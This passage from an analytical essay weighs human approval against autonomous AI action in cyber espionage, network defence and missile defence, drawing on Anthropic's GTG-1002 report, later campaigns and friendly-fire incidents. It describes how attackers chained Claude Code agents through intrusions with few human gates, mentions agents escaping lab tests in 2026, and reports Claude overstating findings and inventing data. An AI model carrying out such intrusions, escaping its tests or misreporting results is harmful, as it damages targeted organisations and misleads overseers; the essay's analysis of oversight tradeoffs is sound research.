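Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, applied similar reasoning to armed forces in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, but argues that superiority doesn't guarantee security. Complex new systems will have accidents, and armed forces will sometimes lose control of what they build. Deterrence doesn't prevent these accidents because it only discourages deliberate attacks. New technology also spreads quickly to countries that may spend less on safety.

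A slower military power therefore can't simply wait for its rivals to fail. A company may gain customers when a competitor collapses, but a rival state's accident can also harm its neighbours, for example if a virus or an AI system escapes or a false alarm starts a war. Some military accidents mainly harm the side responsible, as when an air-defence battery shoots down friendly aircraft, and these could weaken a fast power without endangering a cautious one.

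Danzig also sees little and declining benefit in keeping people "in the loop". In Breaking Defense's *Why a human in the loop can't control AI* (2018), he warns that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late, and that designers need to build in safeguards from the start. This applies most directly to people who supervise a fast machine, like the staff at Knight. An advice-only actor avoids part of the problem because nothing happens until a person acts, but that person may still have to rely on information from machines that nobody fully understands.

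Danzig recommends that the United States prepare to be harmed by accidents, including other countries' accidents, and design systems that can recover from failure. He also wants the country to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and joint emergency plans. A slower state that followed this advice would help its faster rivals avoid accidents that might otherwise have held them back.

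## A 2025 espionage campaign run by AI with human approvals

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 attacked real companies by accident. Some months earlier, hackers had deliberately used the same kind of agent for espionage, with people approving its main steps. Anthropic published rough figures for how long those approvals took, so we can estimate how much they slowed the campaign.

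Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, as many as four according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). A Chinese embassy spokesman told the newspaper that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China.

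### An agent with approval gates

A person chose each target and started the system. Claude then explored the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People decided whether to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

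In an advice-only group, people would have made those four to six decisions and the hundreds of smaller ones in between, such as which service to examine next or which password to try where, and carried them all out. GTG-1002 left the smaller decisions and the execution to Claude, but Claude still waited for human approval at the main decision points. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that a person reviewed Claude's findings from exploring before it started testing for weaknesses.

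This was an unusual way to use AI at the time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. People used Claude to develop tools such as malware in 69% of these cases, but to move through a network they had already entered in only 6.5%. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it linked the stages of an attack and let the AI carry them out. The scoring system is Anthropic's own and measures how worrying a case is, not how much damage it did.

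### What the approvals cost

Anthropic gives approximate times for two phases. If the AI waits while a person reviews its work, removing the person saves this share of the total:

share saved = review time / (AI's working time + review time)

The ranges don't show which reviews went with which tasks, so the answer depends on how one pairs them.

| Phase | AI's work | Person's review | Short review, long task | Both short or both long | Long review, short task |
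|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 3–4% | 14% |
| Extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 4–5% | 14% |

Removing the people would therefore have saved about 1 to 14% of the time, and probably around 4%, since longer tasks usually produce more to review. By Amdahl's law, human review would take up a larger share of the time if the AI were faster. If Claude had worked ten times as fast and the reviews had taken just as long, they would have made up 8 to 63% of the total.

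This calculation leaves out the time the AI spent waiting for a review to start. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. If Claude began a four-hour task at three in the afternoon, it would finish at seven, and the results would wait 14 hours for a ten-minute review. Removing the reviewer would then save 78% of the time instead of 4%.

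Klein's information comes from logs of the group's use of Claude, so the agents seem to have been idle on most nights and weekends. A nine-hour day, five days a week, covers 45 of the week's 168 hours, so agents that didn't have to wait for office hours could have worked 3.7 times as long. A night shift would have recovered much of that time without removing any approvals, and the group may not have been in a hurry.

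Waiting for human approval also matters less when one person supervises many operations, because the others continue while one waits. At the reported review and task times, one reviewer could keep at least seven agents busy, and over a hundred if every review took two minutes and every task took four hours.

### Doing every step by hand

Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without agents. If one operator with agents did the work of ten, that operator working by hand would have needed about ten times as long. The one to four hours of AI work before and during a break-in would have become 10 to 40 hours, or 1 to 4.5 of the group's working days. Extracting the data would have taken two to seven days.

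An advice-only group would probably have done better than that, because Klein seems to have been comparing the campaign with hackers who had no AI, and advisers could still have supplied plans, code and analysis. But the pace of Claude's requests suggests that carrying out the work by hand would have been slow. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. If it made two requests a second and a person needed ten seconds to carry out each one, the work would take 20 times as long. That figure is too high for the whole campaign, since many of the requests presumably involved reading stolen data rather than taking action. A tenfold slowdown is a reasonable guess, and a few-fold slowdown is possible.

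Much of the agents' advantage may have come from running many at once rather than from the speed of each one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers, with the university's permission. The best agent system, ARTEMIS, found nine real weaknesses in ten hours. The professionals, who were asked to work for at least ten hours, found an average of about seven each. An agent of that period thus worked at roughly the pace of one good professional, but GTG-1002 could run many agents against different targets at the same time.

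An advice-only state could make up for that by hiring more professionals. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional at $60 an hour and that of some versions of ARTEMIS at $18. At those rates, ten professionals would cost $600 an hour, and one professional with ten agents would cost $240. A large intelligence service could probably afford the difference, but it might struggle to find enough skilled people.

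### What the human checks added

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that these exaggerations made human review necessary. At the approval gates, people could question a result and send Claude back to check it.

Lin and colleagues found a similar difference in reliability. Eight of the ten professionals reported only real weaknesses, while 82% of the findings from one version of ARTEMIS and 55% from the other were real. At those rates, a review may even save time. If each false finding sent an agent into a useless two-hour data extraction, working without a check would waste an average of 22 minutes per finding for the better version and 54 for the worse one, compared with ten minutes for a long review. In practice,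 an agent would usually discover within minutes that a password was useless, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the saving is likely to be smaller.

A case from 2026 also favours human involvement. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the records of a Chinese-speaking hacker who let an agent choose targets and attack them unattended. The agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes, but all of its attacks failed. The same hacker's manual attacks took data from three organisations and gained control of 11 systems. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the two sets of attacks exploited different flaws and Unit 42 thinks the agent would have succeeded against less carefully configured targets. Unit 42 discovered the operation because the agent had mistakenly made the hacker's files publicly accessible.

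How much such errors matter depends on the target. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that fast but error-prone attacks suit criminals and states that want to break into as many organisations as possible, because they can move on after a failure. A spy agency that wants one well-protected leader's messages cannot switch to another target, and a clumsy attempt may alert the victim. A careful human operation is safer for that agency, so an advice-only service is at little disadvantage to an autonomous agent.

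### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had used only standard techniques that existing tools detect. He also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check the story or find the attackers in their own networks. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thought Anthropic deserved credit for disclosing the campaign, but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, who doubted the 90% figure and thought ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiency.

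Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Several people wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen.

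Anthropic's figures are imprecise. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands in total, often several per second. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that in the full report the 80 to 90% refers to tactical work, but in the shorter post it refers to the whole campaign. Neither version appears to count the work of building the attack system, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part. Anthropic presents the review times as examples and does not explain how it measured them.

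Uren answers the complaint about standard techniques by pointing out that the system linking them was new, and that ready-made tools are to be expected in an experiment with AI. That seems right, and later cases leave little doubt that agents can carry out attacks. The doubts about the AI's share of the work matter more for estimating how much labor the same attacks would take by hand. If people supplied 10 to 20% of the effort, agents let them do five to ten times as much. If people supplied half, the gain was only twofold, and an advice-only group could have matched it by doubling its staff.

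### Human involvement in later campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People were involved to very different degrees:

| Group | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, linked to Russian espionage | Ran phishing campaigns, carried out parts of intrusions and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Made each targeting decision and refined the AI's instructions |
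| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Broke into systems and stole data from many victims, sometimes for hours or days with little supervision | Set general goals and extorted money |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | Helped attack 42 political and related organisations, at least 14 of them successfully | Chose the targets and directed the agents |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searched for software flaws around the clock and collected documents on a schedule | Built the tools, used the results and took part in intrusions |

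In one GTG-50014 operation, agents did nearly all of the work and took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A team with GTG-1002's office hours would have worked for at most 18 of those hours. Anthropic also describes an intrusion that went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

A single group could use several arrangements at once. GTG-20006 had a person choose each target, but let scheduled jobs renew stolen access and copy victims' files without human involvement. People generally still decided whom to attack, how to profit and whether the results were good enough. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Anthropic concludes that autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but doesn't by itself determine how much harm the operation does.

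Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common unattended attacks have become. Anthropic also sees only attackers who use Claude, and it can ban those it notices, which may push the most autonomous operations towards other models.

In November 2026 Google reported what it believes is the first attack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitors updates to widely used software, infers which flaws they fix, and attacks computers automatically. Judging by the stolen data, its targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The system was fast but left plenty of traces for investigators. Its attacks work only until the targets install the update, so it could lose victims if it had to wait overnight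 for approval. GTG-1002, which worked office hours, had no comparable deadline.

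## Defending networks against attacks that spread in minutes

Spies like GTG-1002 can take the weekend off because they decide when to attack. The defender of a network has to respond when the attack comes, usually in five steps:

1. *Detect*: software notices something odd, such as an accountant's laptop logging in to a server it has never used.
2. *Investigate*: somebody works out whether this is an intruder or an accountant with a new task.
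3. *Approve*: a person with the authority to disrupt the business agrees to act.
4. *Contain*: staff or software cut the affected computers off from the network and block stolen accounts.
5. *Repair*: staff remove whatever the intruder left behind, close the gap and restore lost data.

Repair can take weeks, but the intruder has already lost access when it begins, so the defender is racing the intruder only during the first four steps. An advice-only defender can automate detection and leave most of the investigation to AI. People still have to approve the containment and carry it out, unless a pre-authorised rule covers the case.

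### A ten-minute approval against a 29-minute intrusion

*Breakout time* is the time an intruder needs to move from the first compromised computer to another in the same network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from about 48 the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. In another case the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

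Suppose automated detection and containment take ten seconds each, investigation takes people ten minutes and AI one minute, and approval takes ten minutes. The last column of the table assumes that breakout is equally likely at every moment and takes 29 minutes on average.

| Arrangement | Time until containment | Faster than the 29-minute average? | Faster than the 27-second record? | Intruders who break out first |
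|---|---|---|---|---|
| People investigate and approve | 20 min 20 s | Yes | No | 50% |
| AI investigates, a person approves | 11 min 20 s | Yes | No | 32% |
| AI investigates and acts | 1 min 20 s | Yes | No | 4% |
| A pre-authorised rule acts on the alarm | 20 s | Yes | Barely | 1% |

A ten-minute approval is well under the average breakout time, but it may still come too late to stop about a third of intruders. The assumption behind the last column is crude. It implies that about one intruder in 65 breaks out within 27 seconds, and CrowdStrike has presumably seen enough intrusions that it would have recorded several faster ones if that were true. Even a late approval may save the network, because an intruder who has reached a second computer may still be hours away from anything valuable.

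CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it profits if customers believe that people are too slow. Its average breakout time covers only the criminals it detected and timed, so it excludes intruders who were stopped on the first computer. The company credits AI with much of the acceleration, but the average could have fallen from 48 minutes to 29 for other reasons. An ordinary script with a stolen password could easily reach a second computer in 27 seconds.

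### The case for autonomous defence

The argument for letting machines defend networks again rests on Amdahl's law. Once AI has shortened the investigation to a minute, the ten-minute approval takes up almost 90% of the time until containment, so better advice can save little more time. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hostile hackers, concludes that security teams must be faster than their opponents to win.

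Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell, has made a similar case, arguing that attackers with AI can already do weeks of searching for weaknesses in minutes. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes the agency's plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, without necessarily needing a person to intervene.

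The plan has not yet been carried out, and one of the agency's own officials doubts that the technology is ready. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, writes that an attacker's problems are largely technical. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the rest of the argument. An attacking agent learns at once whether its attack worked, and a failed attack does it little harm. A defending agent often gets no clear sign of success. It also works on the live systems it is meant to protect, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business as thoroughly as an intruder would. Chismon therefore wants a person to judge each action and be accountable for it. For now he recommends low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts, which is advice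 in the strict sense.

CrowdStrike's own history supports him. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals without any attacker being involved. The update had gone to customers' machines automatically because they pay for speed.

### Fast attacks before AI

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins (writing as MalwareTech, 2026) rejects two sales claims, that AI has brought attacks to machine speed and that only AI can stop them. Hutchins is known for stopping WannaCry, a *worm* (a program that spreads itself between computers) that encrypted files around the world in 2017. He points out that attacks have spread without human help since 1988, when the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours.

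His most striking example is SQL Slammer. In 2003 the number of computers it had infected doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it reached nearly every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. At that rate, a worm that starts on one computer needs

8.5 × log₂(n) seconds

to infect n of them, or 85 seconds for a thousand. Nobody could have approved anything in time. An AI agent would have struggled too, since a language model can take several seconds over one decision. Hutchins reckons that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a "hello".

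Hutchins concludes that preparing protection beforehand works better than reacting fast, and that this preparation doesn't require AI. The history of Slammer and WannaCry supports this. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that Slammer used six months before the outbreak, and a fix for WannaCry's two months before, so an organisation that took several weeks to approve and install either fix was still safe. Hutchins himself stopped WannaCry's encryption by hand, by registering a web address that the program checked before doing damage, but few attacks contain such a check.

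A worm isn't much like a skilled intruder. Slammer attacked every machine the same way, so one fix stopped it everywhere. An intruder with stolen passwords explores the network and chooses each step to suit it, which used to take a person's time. AI agents shorten that work. They can also write and launch ordinary scripts, so the model's slowness matters only when there is something to decide. The worms show that people can't react to the fastest attacks and that some of these attacks were preventable, but we can't tell from them whether AI will make the more careful kind of intrusion much more common.

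Hutchins also wrote on 3 September 2026 that most attackers weren't adopting generative AI, "at least not yet", but that view soon looked less certain.

### What defenders saw in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using agent software built for *red teaming*, in which hired testers attack a client's network to find its weaknesses. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

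The NCSC found that the agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers. They could find a forgotten password or key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and had no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. They were also easy to detect, though the agency thinks this could change. It judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

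These findings support CrowdStrike on speed and Hutchins on the remedy. If attackers use weaknesses that the victim could have fixed a month earlier, a defender loses very little by deliberating for an hour over each fix. This holds only while attacks stay familiar. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

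### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, server operators across the internet had to patch two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. No fix had existed a month earlier.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the two flaws had been known since an outside audit in 2024. PHP's security team works by consensus, and each possible fix seemed likely to break existing software or open a new weakness. No one had yet found a way to take over a server with the flaw, so work on it stalled and restarted for months. It became urgent after a review by AI companies in August 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI said that the security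 firm Calif had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two flaws.

Word leaked before the fixes were released. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) collected the reports as they came in, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) adds records from the company's *honeypots*, decoy servers set up to attract attacks.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's honeypots records an attempt to use the flaws |
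| 20 October, 21:57 | First suspicious request reaches OffSeq's honeypots |
| 21 October, 02:00–08:00 | Several attackers, by Amazon's account, try the flaws on its honeypots |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 21 October, 16:21 | Attempts of a second type reach OffSeq |
| 24 October | A honeypot records the first confirmed takeover |
| 25 October | The security company Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |

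Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI maintained AI had found the flaws before attackers did. AI may have discovered them first, but at least one attacker was trying to use them four days before a fix was generally available. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them.

The hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network by the day after the fixes were released. On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline because they preferred an outage to a break-in. They made that decision within hours, and going offline worked as well against a fast attacker as against a slow one. But the fixes covered only the four newest versions of PHP, while the flaws went back to version 5.4, and Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions.

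The feared wave of attacks didn't come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the situation in late October, and by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. One explanation is that the attack needs several requests to reach the same slot in the server's memory. This works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Some attackers still succeeded, as the 25 servers show. Dream thinks that campaign was Chinese and AI-assisted, and the victims included systems linked to the US government.

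An organisation that took a day to approve the update probably came to no harm, since the first confirmed takeover came three days after the release. Defenders were lucky that the flaws were difficult to exploit. With an easier flaw, the attackers' four-day head start would have hurt autonomous and advice-only defenders alike, because neither had anything to install. The most damaging human delay was the long argument over the fix. AI advice helped to end it by showing how serious the flaw was, but the fear of shipping the wrong fix was reasonable, since a faster decision could have broken much of the web.

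### Finding and fixing flaws in advance

Defenders can use AI advice before an attack, when taking an hour to read it does little harm. The best-known measurement of AI finding and repairing software flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help to search widely used open-source programs into which the organisers had planted flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, at a cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

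Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the total combines the results of seven systems, so a defender with only one of them would have found fewer. But an advice-only defender can still use such a system, because a patch is only a proposal until somebody installs it. The defender can spend a day checking each patch and still be far ahead of an attacker who hasn't found the flaw.

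In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes written by its CodeMender agent in six months, and that researchers had reviewed every fix before sending it. A year later, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in the kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. He credited AI with helping to find and fix vulnerabilities faster, though it is unclear how many of them AI found. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

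Human review becomes a bottleneck at that volume. If one engineer needs an hour to check a fix, checking a thousand a month takes about six full-time engineers. A large project could find them, but many small ones depend on one or two volunteers. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, as the automated system that Google reported in November did, so every organisation using the software must install the update promptly. Most can do so with a pre-authorised rule, such as "install security updates from this supplier overnight, on a tenth of the machines first". Starting with a tenth of the machines would have prevented most of the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update.

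False alarms can use up the time that AI saves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, complained in July 2025 that only about 5% of the year's security reports described a real flaw. Chatbots had written many of the others. Each report took three or four people half an hour or more each, or at least 30 hours of work per real flaw. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send junk. The systems in DARPA's contest could show that a flaw was real by running the program and making it crash. Defenders who require such a demonstration before anyone reads a report will miss some real flaws but avoid most of the wasted hours.

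### Barriers and isolation rules

Some flaws will always remain, so defenders also limit how far an intruder can get. They divide the network so that computers in one part can't freely contact those in another. Suppose a worm as fast as Slammer gets into a company with a thousand vulnerable computers. If the network is undivided, the worm infects them all in 85 seconds. If the company has split them into 20 groups of 50, the worm infects one group in 48 seconds and stops there, with 5% of the machines. The barrier works even if nobody is awake to respond. An AI adviser can help plan the division by mapping which computers need to communicate, a tedious job that people often put off. A skilled intruder may get through a barrier with a stolen password, but that takes time and gives the defender another chance to notice.

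Pre-authorised isolation deals with intruders who are already inside the network. The security team might approve a rule in advance that any office laptop trying to log in to more than 20 other computers within a minute is disconnected until someone has checked it. The software acts within seconds, and the team knows exactly what it will do.

Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, q the chance that the intruder breaks out while a person decides, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of isolating a healthy machine. Acting at once is better than waiting if

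p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a breakout would cost £200,000 and a ten-minute wait gives the intruder a 30% chance of one. If cutting off a laptop wastes £100 of working time, doing so automatically is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 600 is real. If cutting off a hospital's records server by mistake costs £500,000, almost 90% of alarms must be real. The hospital would do better to let a person decide about the server and isolate the laptops around it automatically.

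Chismon proposes judging each automated action by much the same considerations: its reach, impact and predictability, how critical the system is, and whether staff can reverse the action. Staff can reconnect a laptop in a minute, but they may be unable to restore a deleted account or a wiped disk. Attackers can also exploit isolation rules by deliberately setting off alarms until the company has disconnected itself. A sensible rule therefore has a limit, such as isolating at most 50 machines an hour before a person has to take over. A fast worm would exceed that limit within a minute, leaving only the barriers to contain it.

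## Missile defence: decisions due within seconds

Armed forces have used pre-authorised rules against fast attacks for decades. In 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, and navies realised that a small, cheap missile could destroy a large ship. Later missiles flew a few metres above the waves, so a ship's radar detected them only at the last moment. American planners also expected the Soviet Union to fire many at once. The United States introduced three defences that could fire without waiting for a person: the Phalanx gun in 1980, the Aegis system, which links a warship's radar to its missiles, in 1983, and the army's Patriot missile batteries soon afterwards.

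### How long a crew has

A ship's radar can't see past the curve of the Earth. It first detects a low-flying missile at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the water therefore picks up a missile flying at three metres when it is about 25 km away, however powerful the radar is. At 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives 36 seconds later.

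Only part of that time is available for the decision. Suppose that the ship needs five seconds to establish a track and two to launch an interceptor, which averages 900 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 2 km away. The decision window is then

(R − m)/v − m/u − 7 seconds

where R is the detection distance, m the distance of the interception, v the missile's speed and u the interceptor's. For the 700-metre-a-second missile, this leaves about 24 seconds. If the crew also wants time to check for three seconds whether the interceptor missed, and then fire another, it has to decide within 11.

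| Missile's speed | Time until impact | Decision window for one shot | Decision window for two shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 83 s | 67 s | 58 s |
| 700 m/s | 36 s | 24 s | 11 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 25 s | 14 s | None |

An officer who takes 15 seconds to approve firing has time for only one shot at the 700-metre-a-second missile instead of two. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, the missile's chance of getting through rises from 9% to 30%. If eight such missiles arrive together and the officer needs five seconds for each, they hit the ship before the officer has considered the last one.

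Better advice can't give the officer much more time. An AI that cut tracking time from five seconds to one would add four seconds, while an aircraft that spotted the missile 100 km away would add 107. So a navy that uses AI only for advice should probably spend its money on earlier warning.

### Approvals, vetoes and standing rules

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computer classifies each object on the radar and displays the result as an icon. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve every shot. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe one officer who identifies the target and decides whether to fire, and an assistant who fires. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The operator can prevent a mistaken shot only by noticing the mistake in time.

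The captain of an Aegis ship can choose how much to delegate. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the options in *Army of None* (2018). They range from people controlling each engagement to a mode called Auto-Special, in which the crew sets conditions such as speed, altitude and direction, and the ship fires at anything that meets them. The crew can still stop the firing with a switch.

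Phalanx is the last line of defence, with a range of about 1.5 km. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second covers that distance in about two seconds, so nobody has time to approve the shot. Once a person has switched the gun to automatic, it searches, tracks and fires by itself.

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the risks of leaving Phalanx on standby and of letting it fire automatically. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was on standby. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it hit, and 37 sailors died. The gun might not have saved them, since the ship's own structure probably blocked its view. In February 1991, a Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* fired automatically at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. The gun worked as intended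 in January 2024, when USS *Gravely* used it to destroy a Houthi missile about a mile away, a distance a subsonic missile covers in roughly five seconds.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* explains that the battery mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond.

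The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that they had followed their rules for self-defence. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if they had held their fire.

FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning it was operating without its usual link to headquarters. People still made the decision to fire, but without the link they had little information besides the computer's mistaken classification.

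Days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer ordered the battery to ready them in case it needed to shoot, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. According to other summaries, a person approved the launch. If Scharre is right, the officer unintentionally removed the last human check.

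Patriot appears to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the war, by the count Fox News reported, so two of the 11 objects it destroyed were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions. If Patriot mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms. Almost a third of its alarms would then be false if there were nine real missiles, but only 1% if there were 400. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a massive attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

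The board wanted operators to have more control and, according to SpaceNews, thought they should have played a greater role in choosing targets. An army briefing from 2003 had already advised running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also acknowledged that the system had been poor at identifying aircraft in earlier exercises.

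### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, William Rogers, believed an F-14 fighter was diving to attack and authorised the missile launch himself.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's computer had tracked the aircraft correctly. The recorded data showed it climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed, and one had linked it to a military code that probably came from another aircraft. Fogarty blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious tendency to make evidence fit expectations. The attack on the *Stark* a year earlier had given the crew good reason to expect an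 attack.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, so better advice could well have saved the airliner. The ship's large screens didn't display altitude, and the crew had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A warning that it was climbing and sending a civilian code would have taken a few seconds to read. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat.

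An automatic rule limited to missiles skimming the sea at 700 metres a second would also have spared the airliner, which was about four kilometres up and flying at less than 200 metres a second.

### When a human check helps

These cases, which make human approval look useless or harmful, are a biased sample. Governments investigate when their forces shoot down an aircraft by mistake, but they seldom publish anything about aircraft that a crew correctly spared, so nobody can calculate from these inquiries how often a human check prevents a mistake.

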